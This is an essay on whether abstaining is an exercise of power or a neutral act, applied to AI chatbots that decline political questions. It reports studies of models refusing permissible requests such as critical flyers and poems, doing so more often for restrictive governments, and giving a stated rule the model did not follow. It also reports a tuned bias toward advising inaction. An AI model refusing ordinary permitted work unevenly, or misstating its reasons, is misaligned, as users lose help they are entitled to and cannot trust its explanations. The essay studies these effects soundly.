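There is firmer evidence that people blame harmful inaction less than harmful action. In 1991 Mark Spranca, Elisa Minsk and Baron described a tennis player who wants to weaken a rival who has a food allergy. In one version he recommends a dish that will make the rival ill, and in another he says nothing while the rival orders it. His intention and the result are the same, but participants often judged the recommendation to be worse. When Jamison, Yay and Feldman repeated the experiment with 313 people in 2020, participants who read about the recommendation rated it as more immoral than others rated the silence, by a little under half a standard deviation.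 The experiments cannot settle whether it is a mistake to judge silence more lightly, because that is a moral question.

Inaction usually preserves the status quo, so most of these experiments cannot distinguish a preference for inaction from a preference for the status quo. Ritov and Baron tried to separate them in 1992 with scenarios in which things would change unless somebody acted. Participants reacted more strongly to bad results that came from acting, even when the act had kept things as they were. Maurice Schweitzer reported in 1994 that people also preferred the status quo for its own sake. If voters react as Ritov and Baron's participants did, they will more readily forgive a legislature for letting inflation erode the minimum wage than for voting to cut it by the same amount.

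## When abstaining counts as power and when it counts as neutral

People who object to an abstention often complain both that the abstaining body used power and that it took a side. Either complaint can be true without the other, so each needs its own test. A football referee who awards a penalty that both teams accept has exercised power over the match but is still neutral. A spectator who shouts for one team isn't neutral but has no power over the result.

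### The sentry and the residents' board

Bachrach and Baratz's 1963 definition of power is the strictest test in this debate. It requires that A and B be in conflict and that B give in for fear of what A might do. They illustrated it with a sentry who orders strangers to halt or be shot. The sentry has no power over a soldier who halts because he believes in obeying sentries, since the gun made no difference. He also has no power over a man who runs at the gate and dies, because that man did not comply. A third man, who wants to die, ignores the order so that the sentry will shoot. Bachrach and Baratz concluded that this man has power over the sentry, who would face dishonour or prison for failing to fire.

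Most abstainers do not have power in this sense. When the residents' board declines to rule on parking, it may have no quarrel with the household that complained, and it doesn't threaten the household with anything new. The household stays out of the reserved spaces because the board would tow its car. But the board was already towing cars before anyone complained, so its power lies in the towing and not in the refusal to rule. The justices who dismissed *Naim* did not threaten anybody either, although Virginia's prosecutors did. Bachrach and Baratz thought the US Supreme Court had widespread influence and authority over Americans, but that "its power is slight indeed".

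### A wider definition and what it costs

Anyone who says that these abstainers exercised power needs a broader definition. In 1974 Lukes proposed that A exercises power over B when A affects B "in a manner contrary to B's interests". A need not threaten B, and can exercise power by failing to act. By this definition, the justices exercised power over Ham Say Naim if they would have ruled in his favour had they not abstained.

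The definition covers far too much. A woman who could have given $50 to a clinic but bought shoes instead would be exercising power over its patients, and so would millions of other people. Lukes saw this problem and argued that only significant effects should count, because "we all affect each other in countless ways all the time". He also accepted that people will disagree, for moral and political reasons, about which effects are significant.

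Bachrach and Baratz raised a version of this objection in a 1963 footnote. Harold Lasswell and Abraham Kaplan had written in *Power and Society* (1950) that to have power is to be taken into account in what others do. Bachrach and Baratz replied that wheat traders take some account even of a farmer who sells a thousandth of one percent of the crop, and that people who stay home help decide a close election. If all of them have power, a researcher will find it widely spread in every town. The pluralists had reported much the same about New Haven, so critics of pluralism who count every abstainer as powerful may end up supporting the pluralists.

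Lukes later called his own definition a mistake, for other reasons. In the 2005 edition he preferred to define power as the ability to bring about significant effects, which a person can have without ever using and can use to help others as well as to harm them. On that view, a board that could reassign the parking has power over the household whether it votes or stays silent. Its silence doesn't prove that it used the power, and critics have to ask whether it was responsible for the result.

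### Ability, foresight and role

One way to limit the charge is to apply it only to people who could have changed the outcome. Lukes argues that calling something an exercise of power assumes the person could have acted differently. He discusses Peter Morriss's *Power: A Philosophical Analysis*, which holds that the connection between power and responsibility is "essentially negative". People can escape blame by showing that they lacked power, much as an alibi clears a suspect. Justice Holmes made this defense in *Giles v. Harris* when he argued that ordering Alabama to register black voters would achieve nothing.

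Such defences are hard to check because the person making one usually benefits from it. Hayward and Lukes (2012), in *Nobody to Shoot?*, debate the point using Hurricane Katrina, which flooded New Orleans in 2005. Defense Secretary Donald Rumsfeld explained the slow federal response by saying that, under the Constitution, state and local officials respond first. Paul McHale, an assistant secretary, accepted that the Pentagon could physically have sent combat troops without the governor's consent but thought it would have been wrong, so he was describing a choice. Warren Evans, a sheriff in Michigan, ignored his own governor's plea to wait for a formal request before sending food, water and a rescue team. So some officials felt free to act, although a sheriff who sends supplies breaks a much weaker rule than a president who sends soldiers to police a city.

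A second limit is that people exercise power only if they could have known the effects of what they did or failed to do. In an example from Lukes, a drug company that sells a dangerous medicine exercises power over the people who take it, even if its scientists don't know about the danger, because they could have found out. Cigarette companies did not exercise this kind of power before anyone suspected that smoking was harmful. By the same reasoning, the Illinois legislators who drew congressional districts in 1901 were not exercising power over the Chicago voters of 1946. The members who left those districts unchanged in the 1940s were exercising power over those voters, because they could have read the census.

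Neither limit excludes the woman who bought shoes, since she could have helped and knew it. But nobody appointed her to fund the clinic, whereas the residents' board exists to settle questions like parking. In the dialogue, Lukes points out that holding an office can make people answerable for problems they did not cause. The law may hold a company's officer responsible for a bankruptcy he had no part in, and voters may expect a mayor to deal with a housing shortage that began before she was born.

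This limit is less useful when a body defines its own role, as the Supreme Court did in *Rucho*. If a court could avoid responsibility by announcing a smaller role, the limit would excuse some of the abstentions that critics most object to.

In *On power and responsibility*, Clarissa Hayward (2006) objects that these limits leave out too much. She argues that Lukes draws too sharp a line between power and "structural constraint", which comes from laws, institutions and habits rather than from any particular person. Her main example in the dialogue is American housing. Up to the early 1960s, the Federal Housing Administration insured the mortgages on close to a third of new homes, and less than 2 percent of those mortgages went to African Americans. The agency has stopped discriminating, but homeowners who move to places with low taxes and good schools help sustain the pattern without intending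 to.

No single family could change this, so by Lukes's tests the families may not be exercising power. Hayward would still call it power, because people made these arrangements and could remake them. She follows the philosopher Iris Young in holding that everyone who contributes to the pattern shares a political responsibility to change it, even if nobody is to blame. Lukes replies that officials who could do something about housing are powerful to that extent, and that calling the structure powerful makes it easier for them to blame "the system". Morriss would avoid this dispute, because he thinks critics can condemn a society for leaving people powerless without showing that anyone intended or foresaw it.

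Hayward's view is more helpful for Springdale, where custom kept the school administrators quiet and nobody had refused them anything. Critics of an abstention don't need that view, because they can name the board or court that declined to rule and ask what it could have done.

They may still disagree about the people who gained. The mill owners who benefit from an indifferent committee chair have done nothing to get their way, and the political scientist Keith Dowding would call them lucky, not powerful. *Power and luck* (2012) argues that such a narrow definition carries its own moral and political assumptions, and closes off questions by treating them as non-political. It may be fair to call the owners lucky, but it would be misleading to call the outcome luck, since the chair could have changed it.

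### Whether inaction favours the stronger side

Even if an abstainer has exercised power, it may have been neutral, as the referee was. A common argument holds that this is impossible. Fisher, Appel and colleagues (2025), in *Political Neutrality in AI Is Impossible*, apply the argument to AI systems and write that taking no action or position "implicitly favors the stronger side". They credit the idea to Noriaki Iwasa's *The Impossibility of Political Neutrality* (2010). In full, the argument would need these premises:

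1. Two parties want incompatible things, so one can gain only if the other loses.
2. If nobody interferes, the stronger party will win.
3. A third party could change the result.
4. The third party does nothing, and the stronger party wins.
5. Anyone who lets a party win, when they could have prevented it, favours that party.

It follows that the third party has favoured the stronger side. The first four premises describe a situation, and an observer can check whether a dispute fits them. The fifth is a claim about what it means to favour someone. Iwasa doesn't make it in this general form and says only that not helping is "sometimes non-neutral". Much of the paper defends the philosopher Joseph Raz, whose book *The Morality of Freedom* (1986) uses two cases that put the fifth premise in doubt.

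Raz took one example from Alan Montefiore. Two children are quarrelling, and each asks their father for support. He knows that the older and stronger child will win if he stays out of it. The older child will also win if he helps both equally, so to change the result he has to help the younger child more. Montefiore remarked that the father's neutrality may look very odd to the younger child. Raz and Iwasa nevertheless think that a father who stays out can be neutral, and that he acts wrongly because he is unfair. On their view, neutrality depends on how much a person helps or hinders each side, and a parent sometimes has good reason not to be neutral.

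Raz's other case is the war between Somalia and Ethiopia, in which Uruguay had no dealings with either country. Suppose Uruguay could have supplied something useful to both armies that only one lacked. By the fifth premise, sending nothing would have favoured the better-supplied country. But most people would say a country breaks its neutrality if it starts sending military supplies to one side after the fighting has begun. Raz concluded that whether Uruguay was neutral depends on the baseline, and that there are no rational grounds for preferring one baseline to another.

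The legal philosopher Wojciech Sadurski disagreed, arguing that countries go to war with reasonable expectations about who will supply them. Neither side was counting on Uruguay, so Uruguay did not hinder anyone by staying out. Iwasa answers that people in the same circumstances can form different expectations. That is true but hardly matters here, because neither government had any reason to expect supplies from Uruguay. A more serious problem is that people's expectations depend on how others have treated them. Gaventa thought repeated defeat had taught residents of Clear Fork Valley not to try, and officials who went on ignoring them would count as neutral by Sadurski's test.

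Raz also distinguished two degrees of neutrality in a conflict. A country that sold food to one side before the war can keep selling it and still be "narrowly" neutral, because people need food whether or not they are fighting. If it sells weapons to that side alone, it isn't neutral even in the narrow sense. "Comprehensive" neutrality covers everything that bears on the war, including food.

The distinction helps to show what is wrong with comparing a residents' board to Uruguay. Uruguay sent nothing to either side. A board that declines to rule on parking but keeps towing cars from the reserved spaces is giving the owners of the large flats what they need to win the dispute, so the critics don't need the fifth premise. A court that dismisses a challenge to a law falls between these two cases, since it usually leaves enforcement to other officials.

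Iwasa's own argument is about distances, and it applies to action as much as to inaction. Suppose people want the state to provide different amounts of something. If one person wants −4 and another wants 6, the state can be neutral by providing 1, which is five points from each. If a third person wants exactly 1, no amount is equally far from all three. With millions of people, there is almost never a neutral amount.

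Doing nothing also favors some people over others. If it means providing 0, the outcome is four points from what the first person wants, six from what the second wants and one from what the third wants. The person whose wishes are closest to the default therefore benefits most, and need not be the strongest. The main beneficiary in Gary was the steel company, but when a jury can't agree, it is the defendant.

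### Neutral reasons and unequal results

These arguments concern neutrality of effect, which means leaving no side better or worse placed relative to its rivals than before. Philosophers who defend a neutral state usually mean neutrality of justification, which is acting for reasons that don't assume any side is right, whatever the effects. Charles Larmore, whom Iwasa quotes, holds that a principle is neutral if people can justify it without relying on their own controversial views of the good life. John Rawls wrote in *Political Liberalism* (1993) that the state may be neutral if it does nothing "intended to favor or promote" one overall view of life rather than another. He thought neutrality of effect was impracticable because any set of institutions will help some ways of life spread and leave others to decline.

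For example, a government might stop funding an official church because it doesn't think officials should judge which religion is true. That reason is neutral among religions, but the effect isn't, because only the official church loses money.

Larmore's test concerns the reasons that someone could give, while Rawls's concerns what the state is trying to do, and these can differ. In *Naim*, the justices' published reason, that the record was unclear, was neutral on interracial marriage, but some of them privately worried about the Court's prestige and the school ruling. A test that considers only published reasons is easy to pass. However, Fisher and colleagues point out that nobody can fully discern a decision-maker's intentions, and that effects are also hard to judge because outcomes are uncertain.

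People harmed by an abstention can reply that the result is the same for them whatever the reason for abstaining. Virginia would still have refused to recognise Naim's marriage if the justices had had a better motive. Raz complained that the kind of neutrality Rawls defends ignores how a policy affects people's chances of a good life. Iwasa goes further and calls this neutrality "no more than rhetoric".

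The losers are right about any single case, but over a series of cases an official's reasons affect the results, as they did with the two council chairs in the gatekeeper model. An official who finds questions too difficult to decide only when her silence would benefit the strong is probably giving a false reason. This check doesn't work where the default always favours the same side. There, even an official with honest and impartial reasons will keep producing the same losers, and once she notices this she can no longer say she didn't foresee it.

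The legal scholar Michael Perry objected that even the decision to be neutral needs a justification, which some people will reject because of their views. A theocrat, for instance, doesn't want the state to be neutral about religion. Perry is right that a government can't be neutral among all views, including views about neutrality itself. But a referee can be neutral between two teams that both accept her, even if they disagree about nearly everything else.

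### A mediator who declines to rule

Suppose a tenant moves out of a flat, and her landlord keeps her $1,200 deposit because of a damaged floor. She says the floor was already damaged when she moved in. Under their lease, if they can't agree, a mediator will hear them both and make a binding ruling. The mediator hears them, finds both stories believable and declines to rule, so the landlord keeps the money. The tenant could sue, but she can't afford the time off work.

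| Test | Verdict on the mediator | Reason |
|---|---|---|
| Power, by the 1963 definition | She did not exercise it. | She has no quarrel with the tenant and threatens her with nothing. |
| Power, by Lukes's 1974 definition | She exercised it if she would otherwise have returned some of the money. | Her refusal left the tenant worse off than a ruling would have. |
| Power, limited by ability, foresight and role | The same. | She could have ruled, she knew who held the deposit, and she had accepted the job of settling the dispute. |
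| Neutrality of effect, compared with the day before the hearing | She was neutral. | The landlord held $1,200 then and holds it now. |
| Neutrality of effect, compared with a ruling | She was not neutral. | If each had an even chance of winning the whole deposit, the refusal moved $600 in expected value from the tenant to the landlord. |
| Neutrality of justification | She was neutral. | "I cannot tell who is right" doesn't assume that either of them is. |

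The two verdicts on effect differ only because they compare the refusal with different things. A ruling is the better comparison here, because the lease promised one and the tenant could reasonably expect it. If she had asked a stranger, who shrugged, comparing her position before and after would make more sense. The verdicts on power would also change if the lease had let the mediator suggest a compromise but not impose one. The mediator's opinion might still have influenced the landlord, but she could not have made him pay.

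Now suppose an independent agency holds the deposit and returns it to the tenant unless the mediator awards it to the landlord. If the mediator declines to rule, for the same reason as before, the tenant gets $1,200. The tenant is still the poorer party and still can't afford to sue. The mediator has as much power as in the first version, but her refusal now benefits the weaker side.

The mediator's reason for declining is also less compelling than it seems. A judge who can't tell which side is right usually still decides, by applying a rule about who has to prove the case. Here, requiring the landlord to prove that the tenant caused the damage would return the deposit to the tenant, while requiring the tenant to prove that she didn't would let the landlord keep it. The mediator could have adopted either rule without believing one story over the other, and the losing side could then have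 disputed her choice. Because the landlord already holds the deposit, declining to decide has the same result as the second rule, but the mediator doesn't have to defend it.

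## What an AI system leaves in place when it declines a question

A chatbot that declines a question leaves the person who asked with whatever she already had, which depends on her request. Suppose a city is about to vote on a measure to cap rents. A tenant asks a chatbot how she should vote and what the measure would do, then asks it to write a flyer attacking the city council for ignoring tenants. The chatbot could decline any one of these requests and grant the other two.

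### An opinion, a topic and a task

If a chatbot explains a ballot measure to cap rents but won't recommend a vote, a tenant who asks how to vote learns more about the measure but still has to decide for herself. Unless the explanation changes her mind, she keeps her existing view. Across many voters, this kind of refusal preserves the existing balance of opinion, which may favour changing the law. If 60 percent of voters already support the cap, the chatbot's refusal leaves it on course to pass.

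Chatbots differ in how firmly they withhold opinions. For *Is the politicization of generative AI inevitable?*, researchers at Brookings, a Washington think tank, gave seven chatbots two quizzes that place people on a political scale, in about the autumn of 2025. When a chatbot refused to answer, the researchers told it up to five times to pick one of the listed options. Google's Gemini still consistently refused, but most of the others answered after one or two reminders. Anthropic's Claude Sonnet 4 regularly answered, while Claude Sonnet 4.5, released that September, refused far more often and sometimes described its choice as arbitrary.

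One quiz also asked for a rating of Democrats and Republicans from 0 to 100. Nearly every chatbot gave both parties 50 or gave no rating. The exception was Arya, built by the social media company Gab to be conservative, which gave Democrats 20 and Republicans 70. Few people use a chatbot to fill in a quiz, and the researchers put each question in a new chat, so the results may not hold for long conversations. They do suggest that most of these systems would give an opinion only if the user insisted after the first refusal.

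If the chatbot won't discuss the measure at all, the tenant needs another source, and whichever side reaches her first gains an advantage. That could be a landlords' association with a large advertising budget or a tenants' union that knocks on doors.

El Touny (2026), in *Silenced by Design*, describes asking Microsoft's Copilot to summarise two publications about the use of AI in the war in Gaza. Copilot refused, citing blocked content, and refused again when El Touny repeated the request later. ChatGPT, Gemini and Grok provided summaries. This is one person's experience, and the refusal had little effect because El Touny could use other chatbots. El Touny points out that a refusal would matter more in an organisation or country where people can use only Copilot.

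If the chatbot won't write the flyer, the tenant has to write it herself. The council has a press office, so a rule against political flyers hurts her more than it hurts the council, even if the rule is the same for both. A tenant whose chatbot has written her job applications and a notice about a lost cat has some reason to expect help with a flyer, whereas the armies in Raz's example were not counting on supplies from Uruguay.

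### Who decides that a question is divisive

The developer may have settled the matter long before the tenant asked, although each of these refusals looks like an abstention because the chatbot openly declined her question. Timoneda (2026), in *Auditing Political Alignment in LLM Assistants*, points out that anyone who writes rules for political answers has to decide which questions have a right answer and which are matters of opinion. Developers build such rules into a model's training and into the standing instructions that accompany each conversation. Some also use a separate classifier, which can block a request before the model receives it.

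An AI developer who puts rent control on a list of divisive subjects practices agenda exclusion, like the chair who leaves a letter off the agenda. The chair's choice affects one building, but OpenAI and Google each have more than 900 million users a month by their own figures. The tenant has no part in drawing up the list and usually can't see it.

A rule against answering divisive questions also gives people a reason to create divisions. If a developer's AI system declines any question that political parties dispute, an industry that profits from public ignorance can stop the system from answering questions on a subject by starting a dispute about it. Most developers seem to have resisted this so far on climate change. Timoneda ran 7,500 scripted conversations with six AI systems, in which a simulated user revealed a randomly assigned political identity, asked a question and pressed twice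 for a direct answer. On climate change and Nazism, five of the six systems kept the same position regardless of the user's political identity.

The six AI systems behaved quite differently on abortion. OpenAI's GPT took positions that matched the user's, while Google's Gemma refused everyone. All six accommodated users' views about pineapple on pizza, so any restraint on abortion was a policy rather than an inability to express a preference.

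The conversations also cast doubt on whether a rule affects every user the same way. Claude took a position on abortion with strongly conservative users 35 percent of the time and with almost nobody else, although it did not adjust its position to suit them. Timoneda cites Urman and Makhortykh, who found that Google's chatbot refused 90 percent of questions about Vladimir Putin in Russian and 19 percent in English. A developer can defend silence as equal treatment only if it does not depend on a user's language or politics.

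Developers can also change the rules without telling anyone. Dai, Lurie and colleagues (2025), in *Longitudinal Monitoring of LLM Content Moderation of Social Issues*, repeatedly asked models from OpenAI and the Chinese company DeepSeek to reproduce passages from Wikipedia on 421 social issues. Because the prompt contained the passage, a model could not have refused for lack of information. OpenAI made no announcement when GPT-4.1's refusals on Israel rose substantially in August 2025, or when GPT-5 began refusing text about medication abortion in early September, around the time that Texas legislators passed a bill allowing lawsuits against people who mail abortion pills.

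The timing doesn't show that the Texas bill caused anything. Refusals were rare overall, between 1.2 and 3.9 percent depending on the model, and GPT-5 refused less than GPT-4.1 on almost every topic. On most subjects, a user could get the text she asked for. The exceptions matter because she would have had no warning of them.

### Requests to criticise a government

The Oversight Board's *Are LLMs Stifling Political Speech?* provides the best evidence on refused tasks. The Board reviews Meta's decisions about what people may post on Facebook and Instagram, and Meta funds it through an independent trust. In March 2026 the Board's researchers tested ten models from six companies, including one Meta model. They chose five places that enforce laws against criticising the authorities (Cambodia, China, Saudi Arabia, Thailand and Turkey) and five that have no such laws or rarely enforce them (Chile,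 Japan, Taiwan, the United Kingdom and the United States).

In each place, the researchers asked about four targets: a named leader, a high office, a governing institution or ruling party, and the government in general. They used seven prompts and repeated every request five times. Two of the prompts asked for critical material: a protest flyer and a satirical poem. On average, the models refused 14 percent of these requests for the permissive places and 34 percent for the restrictive ones.

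The gap did not extend to the other prompts. Three asked for a yes-or-no opinion about the government, and the models refused 41 percent of the time for both groups of places. The last two asked for material that justified or depicted violence, which the models nearly always refused. The averages for flyers and poems also conceal large differences between models:

| Model | Refusals of critical material, permissive places | Refusals of critical material, restrictive places |
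|---|---|---|
| Gemini 3 Flash | 0% | 0% |
| Grok 4 Fast | 0% | 0% |
| GPT-5.2 | 23% | 24% |
| Llama 4 Maverick | 0% | 30% |
| Gemini 3 Pro | 1% | 30% |
| DeepSeek-R1 | 4% | 30% |
| DeepSeek-V3 | 7% | 35% |
| Claude Sonnet 4 | 16% | 59% |

The overall averages imply that the other two models, Claude Opus 4 and GPT-5 mini, together refused roughly 45 percent of requests about permissive places and two-thirds of those about restrictive ones.

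Claude Sonnet 4 refused all five requests for a flyer against Xi Jinping, but wrote all five flyers against Donald Trump and all five against King Charles. At least one of the refusals included the explanation that it could not create such a flyer about Xi "or any other political leader". The Board warns that a model's explanations of its output are not reliable, but the flyers against Trump show that the model was not following that rule.

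These results support the claim that refusal favours incumbents, but part of the support doesn't depend on the gap between 14 and 34 percent. Refusing to write criticism of a government tends to help that government anywhere, because it leaves the critic without a flyer. GPT-5.2 treated the two groups almost identically, and critics in both still went without help about a quarter of the time.

The gap shows that governments that punish their critics got more of this help than governments that tolerate theirs. We can call that unequal without a theory of what a neutral chatbot would do, because the flyers the same model writes against other leaders provide a baseline. In an equal protection case, the baseline is likewise the protection that other people receive.

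The researchers did not ask for flyers praising governments or attacking opposition parties. If the models refuse those requests just as often, they may simply avoid political advocacy about certain countries. That would be a more neutral reason, but the refusals would still hurt the critics more, since an authoritarian government has its own newspapers and broadcasters.

Laws on speech may not explain the gap either. Taiwan had the fifth-highest refusal rate of the ten places, although its laws are permissive. Conversely, Gemini 3 Pro and Llama 4 Maverick wrote every flyer requested against Turkey's president, Recep Tayyip Erdogan. The pattern might reflect how sensitive a subject seems in the training text, or how developers later tuned the models. The Board says it cannot determine the cause, and ten places are too few to tell the possibilities apart.

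The researchers also wrote only in English. They reached the models through cloud services with the optional safety filters switched off, so the companies' own apps may behave differently. Some of the models were already old. Months earlier, Anthropic had replaced Claude Sonnet 4 with Claude Sonnet 4.5, which behaved very differently in the Brookings quizzes.

The requests came from an internet address in Australia, where criticising a foreign king is legal. In Thailand, someone who keeps quiet about the king may be anticipating how the authorities would react. Protesters in Brisbane have much less to fear from Thai law, but some of these models would be less likely to help them than to help people protesting against Trump.

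When the models did give opinions, they were also more likely to say there were no good reasons to protest if the government was restrictive. Their reasoning mentioned risk in 133 of 232 such answers about restrictive governments, compared with 18 of 145 about permissive ones. A warning about prison is useful to a protester in Bangkok because it gives her a reason to be careful, but the danger doesn't show that she has nothing to protest about.

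### Advice to leave things alone

A chatbot that answers every question can still help preserve the status quo if it keeps advising people to do nothing. Cheung, Maier and Lieder (2025), in *Large language models show amplified cognitive biases in moral decision-making*, tested whether language models do this. In the first of their four studies, as Dolan (2025) describes in *New research reveals hidden biases in AI's moral advice*, they gave 13 moral dilemmas, such as whether to report unethical practices, to 285 Americans and to GPT-4-turbo, GPT-4o, Claude 3.5 and Llama 3.1. People often prefer inaction in such cases, and the models preferred it more strongly.

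Separately, the models tended to answer "no". 404 Media's *Fine-Tuning LLMs For ‘Good’ Behavior Makes Them More Likely To Say No* gives the example of a roommate who has a serious problem while you are on an important call. A model with this tendency would answer "no" both when asked whether you should leave the call to help and when asked whether you should stay on it.

In the last study, the version of Llama 3.1 that Meta had tuned for use as a chatbot showed both biases strongly, while the version without this tuning did not. This suggests that the biases come from the tuning, though the comparison covers only one family of models.

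*OMIT the Action* (Lee, Song and colleagues, 2026) tested some newer models on 218 dilemmas, each written in two versions. In one dilemma, a driver has badly injured a deer, and a friend knows how to kill it humanely. In the first version, the friend is waiting for the driver's word, and the model has to say whether the driver should tell him to go ahead. In the second, the friend is about to kill the deer, and the model has to say whether the driver should stop him. A model that answers "no" both times recommends inaction in both versions, although the deer suffers in the first and dies quickly in the second.

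A model that answered by tossing a coin would say "no" to both versions a quarter of the time and "yes" to both equally often. The sign of a preference for inaction is therefore a large gap between the two rates:

| Model | "No" to both versions (inaction) | "Yes" to both versions (intervention) |
|---|---|---|
| GLM-4.6 | 25.2% | 2.3% |
| DeepSeek Chat | 22.0% | 1.8% |
| Claude Sonnet 4.5 | 17.9% | 0.5% |
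| Grok 4.3 | 11.9% | 14.7% |
| GPT-4o | 6.0% | 8.7% |

The first three lean clearly towards inaction, while the last two lean slightly the other way. Cheung and colleagues had found the bias in GPT-4o, among other models, so the result for a given model seems to depend on the dilemmas. Lee and colleagues selected scenarios on which moral theories disagree. On a random sample from the full pool, these five models answered "no" to both versions only 7.5 percent of the time on average, compared with 16.6 percent on the selected scenarios.

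The prompt also affects how often models answer inconsistently. When Lee and colleagues told eight other models to reason step by step before answering, the average rate of double "no" answers fell from 30 to 14 percent. But double "yes" answers rose from 6 to 14 percent, so some of the improvement just replaced one inconsistency with the other.

The prompts in *OMIT the Action* forbade the models to refuse or hedge, so the results don't measure how often a chatbot would decline such a question in ordinary use. But they show that training a model to answer more questions won't necessarily make it less favourable to the status quo.

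### The case for declining

Conversations with AI can change how people think about politics. Timoneda cites two experiments from 2025, by Lin and colleagues and by Hackenburg and colleagues, in which such conversations changed people's candidate preferences and policy views. *Political Neutrality as Balanced Approval* (Stray, Yang and colleagues, 2026) cites a further experiment from 2026, and one from 2024 in which political attitudes changed although nobody intended the AI to persuade.

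Newspapers endorse different candidates, so their effects partly cancel out. A popular chatbot that recommended the same vote to everyone would push in one direction. If 3 million voters asked it about a referendum and its advice changed the vote of one in fifty, that would move 60,000 votes, which could decide a close contest. A developer who doesn't want that influence has a good reason to withhold the chatbot's opinion.

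The reason may be stronger for a system that people trust. *Perceived Political Bias in LLMs Reduces Persuasive Abilities* (2026), an experiment with 2,144 participants, found that a chatbot persuades people less when they think it is politically biased. If so, a chatbot known for staying out of politics would be unusually persuasive if it took a side.

This argument supports withholding an opinion much better than refusing a topic. If information alone can change attitudes, a chatbot that explains the rent cap will influence some voters even if it recommends nothing. It can avoid this only by saying nothing about the cap, which sends voters to campaign leaflets written to persuade them. Refusing to talk may also forgo some benefits. *Challenging Partisan Expectations Reduces Political Polarization* (2026), an experiment with 1,983 participants, reports that people became less polarised after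 talking with chatbots that defied partisan expectations.

The argument is even weaker for refused tasks. The tenant who wants a flyer has already chosen her side, and the people who read it will know it comes from a campaign. A developer might reasonably worry about requests for thousands of flyers, each tailored to a different reader, but it could prohibit those and still let the tenant get her single flyer.

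Defenders of abstention can also say that a chatbot's refusal settles nothing. The tenant can still ask another chatbot, read a newspaper, talk to a neighbour and vote as she likes, whereas after *Rucho* no federal court would hear a claim that a map was too partisan. The mediator had also accepted the job of ruling on the deposit, but no one has appointed the developer to settle the city's arguments about rent. By the test of ability, foresight and role, most chatbot refusals are therefore weak exercises of power.

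An AI system's refusal does more to preserve the status quo when the alternatives run on the same model. The Oversight Board points out that one model may power a company's own chatbot, a bank's customer service tool and a small developer's writing app. A user who switches products may meet the same refusal without knowing why. In the Board's tests, Gemini 3 Flash and Grok 4 Fast wrote every flyer and poem, so she could still find a model that complied, but she would have to know to look for one.

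### Which side gains

No experiment appears to have measured which side gains when a chatbot declines a political question. Timoneda recorded which users met a refusal, but the users were scripted, so the study could not measure any effect on votes. Stray and colleagues asked 7,434 people to rate AI answers. They note that a refusal could show no slant and still not win the most approval, but they did not study what people do after a refusal. Maier told Dolan that it is still an open question whether the models' biased advice sways anyone.

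Researchers could test the effect of refusals during a real referendum campaign by randomly assigning voters to a chatbot that explains the measure and recommends a vote, one that only explains it, or one that refuses the topic, then asking where the voters looked next and how they voted. To tell whether refusals favor the status quo or the better-funded side, they would need several referendums, including some in which the better-funded side wanted to change the law. If refusals send people to campaign advertising, the better-funded side should do better among voters who were refused, whether it supports or opposes changing the law. If refusals mostly make people give up, more of those voters should leave the question blank.

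## Whether a balanced AI answer avoids taking sides

A chatbot asked about the rent cap can also give the case on each side and leave the vote to the tenant. But someone still has to decide which arguments to include, how strongly to put them, and whose views count as a side.

### Eight ways to approximate neutrality

Fisher and colleagues think no answer can be perfectly neutral. A position midway between left and right isn't neutral, because moderation is a political position too. The people who wrote a model's training text and rated its answers had views of their own. A model's wording also varies from one conversation to the next, so even a model that is balanced on average will sometimes favor one side. Fisher and colleagues conclude that developers should aim for approximations of neutrality, and they describe eight. The first four in the table apply to a single answer, the next three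 to one system's answers as a whole, and the last to all the systems that people can use.

| Technique | What it would mean for the rent cap | Main cost |
|---|---|---|
| Refusal | The chatbot declines the question. | The tenant learns nothing. If the chatbot refuses only one side's questions, it is biased overall. |
| Avoidance | It talks about rents in general and never discusses the measure. | She may be confused or annoyed. |
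| Reasonable pluralism | It presents every reasonable view. | The answer is long, someone must decide what is reasonable, and a weak view can look as good as a strong one. |
| Output transparency | It takes a side and labels the answer as slanted. | The slanted answer can still do harm. |
| Uniform neutrality | Landlords and tenants get the same answer. | The answer ignores their circumstances, and it may itself be slanted. |
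| Reflective neutrality | It adopts the politics of whoever is asking. | People hear fewer opposing views. |
| System transparency | The developer publishes the system's known leanings. | People who know about a bias can still be swayed by it. |
| Neutrality through diversity | Chatbots with different leanings compete. | Users get contradictory answers, and some groups can't afford to build a chatbot. |

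Some of these kinds of neutrality conflict. If a landlord and a tenant ask about the cap, uniform neutrality requires the same answer for both, while reflective neutrality may require opposite answers. Timoneda recorded that GPT tended to match users' views on abortion, which would be neutral in the reflective sense but biased in the uniform sense.

Avoiding a question can also favour existing policy. Fisher and colleagues imagine someone asking what share of a budget should go to schools. A chatbot might avoid answering by giving the current share, but that person could take the figure as a recommendation.

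Researchers who tested several models first had to choose the right technique for answering each kind of question, a choice they call subjective. They wanted several views on ordinary political questions and a direct answer to questions based on the Universal Declaration of Human Rights. GPT-4o gave several views on the ordinary political questions 99.3 percent of the time. On the human rights questions, it gave a direct answer 64.6 percent of the time, while Claude 3.5 Sonnet presented several views in 68.8 percent of its answers. Both models have since been replaced, but developers still have to decide which questions are open.

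Presenting a question as open is a claim about the question. In *AI's Political Architecture*, the political scientist Andrew Hall recalls that in February 2024 someone asked Google's Gemini whether Elon Musk's tweets or Hitler had harmed society more. Gemini absurdly treated the question as open, replying that both were bad and that each person had to decide.

### Asking both sides

Once a developer decides that a question is open, it needs a way to tell a fair answer from an unfair one. Stray (2025), in *A Practical Definition of Political Neutrality for AI*, proposes asking people on each side of the dispute whether an answer fairly represents their view alongside the others. The best answer is the one with the highest approval that all sides can reach together. Stray calls this "maximum equal approval" and compares it to Wikipedia's rule that the main participants in a dispute should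 be able to agree that an article presents their views accurately.

Stray considered a simpler rule, that an AI system should not change anyone's vote, and rejected it. In a 2024 experiment by Yujin Potter and colleagues, conversations with several language models moved people's voting intentions towards Joe Biden by up to two percentage points. A developer could train a model until that shift disappeared, but the model might then have to hide a good argument from a voter, or even lie to her, to stop her from changing her mind. Stray therefore asks only that both sides find the presentation fair, even if it changes some people's opinions.

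Suppose a developer has three draft answers about the rent cap and surveys the cap's supporters and opponents:

| Draft | Supporters who call it fair | Opponents who call it fair | Gap |
|---|---|---|---|
| A | 70% | 40% | 30 points |
| B | 60% | 58% | 2 points |
| C | 30% | 30% | 0 points |

The developer first discards any draft if another does better with one side and at least as well with the other. This removes draft C, because B does better with both sides. A and B stay, because supporters prefer A and opponents prefer B. Economists call the remaining drafts the Pareto frontier. The developer then picks the one with the smallest gap between the two sides, which is B. Without the first step, the developer would have picked C, which most people on both sides thought unfair.

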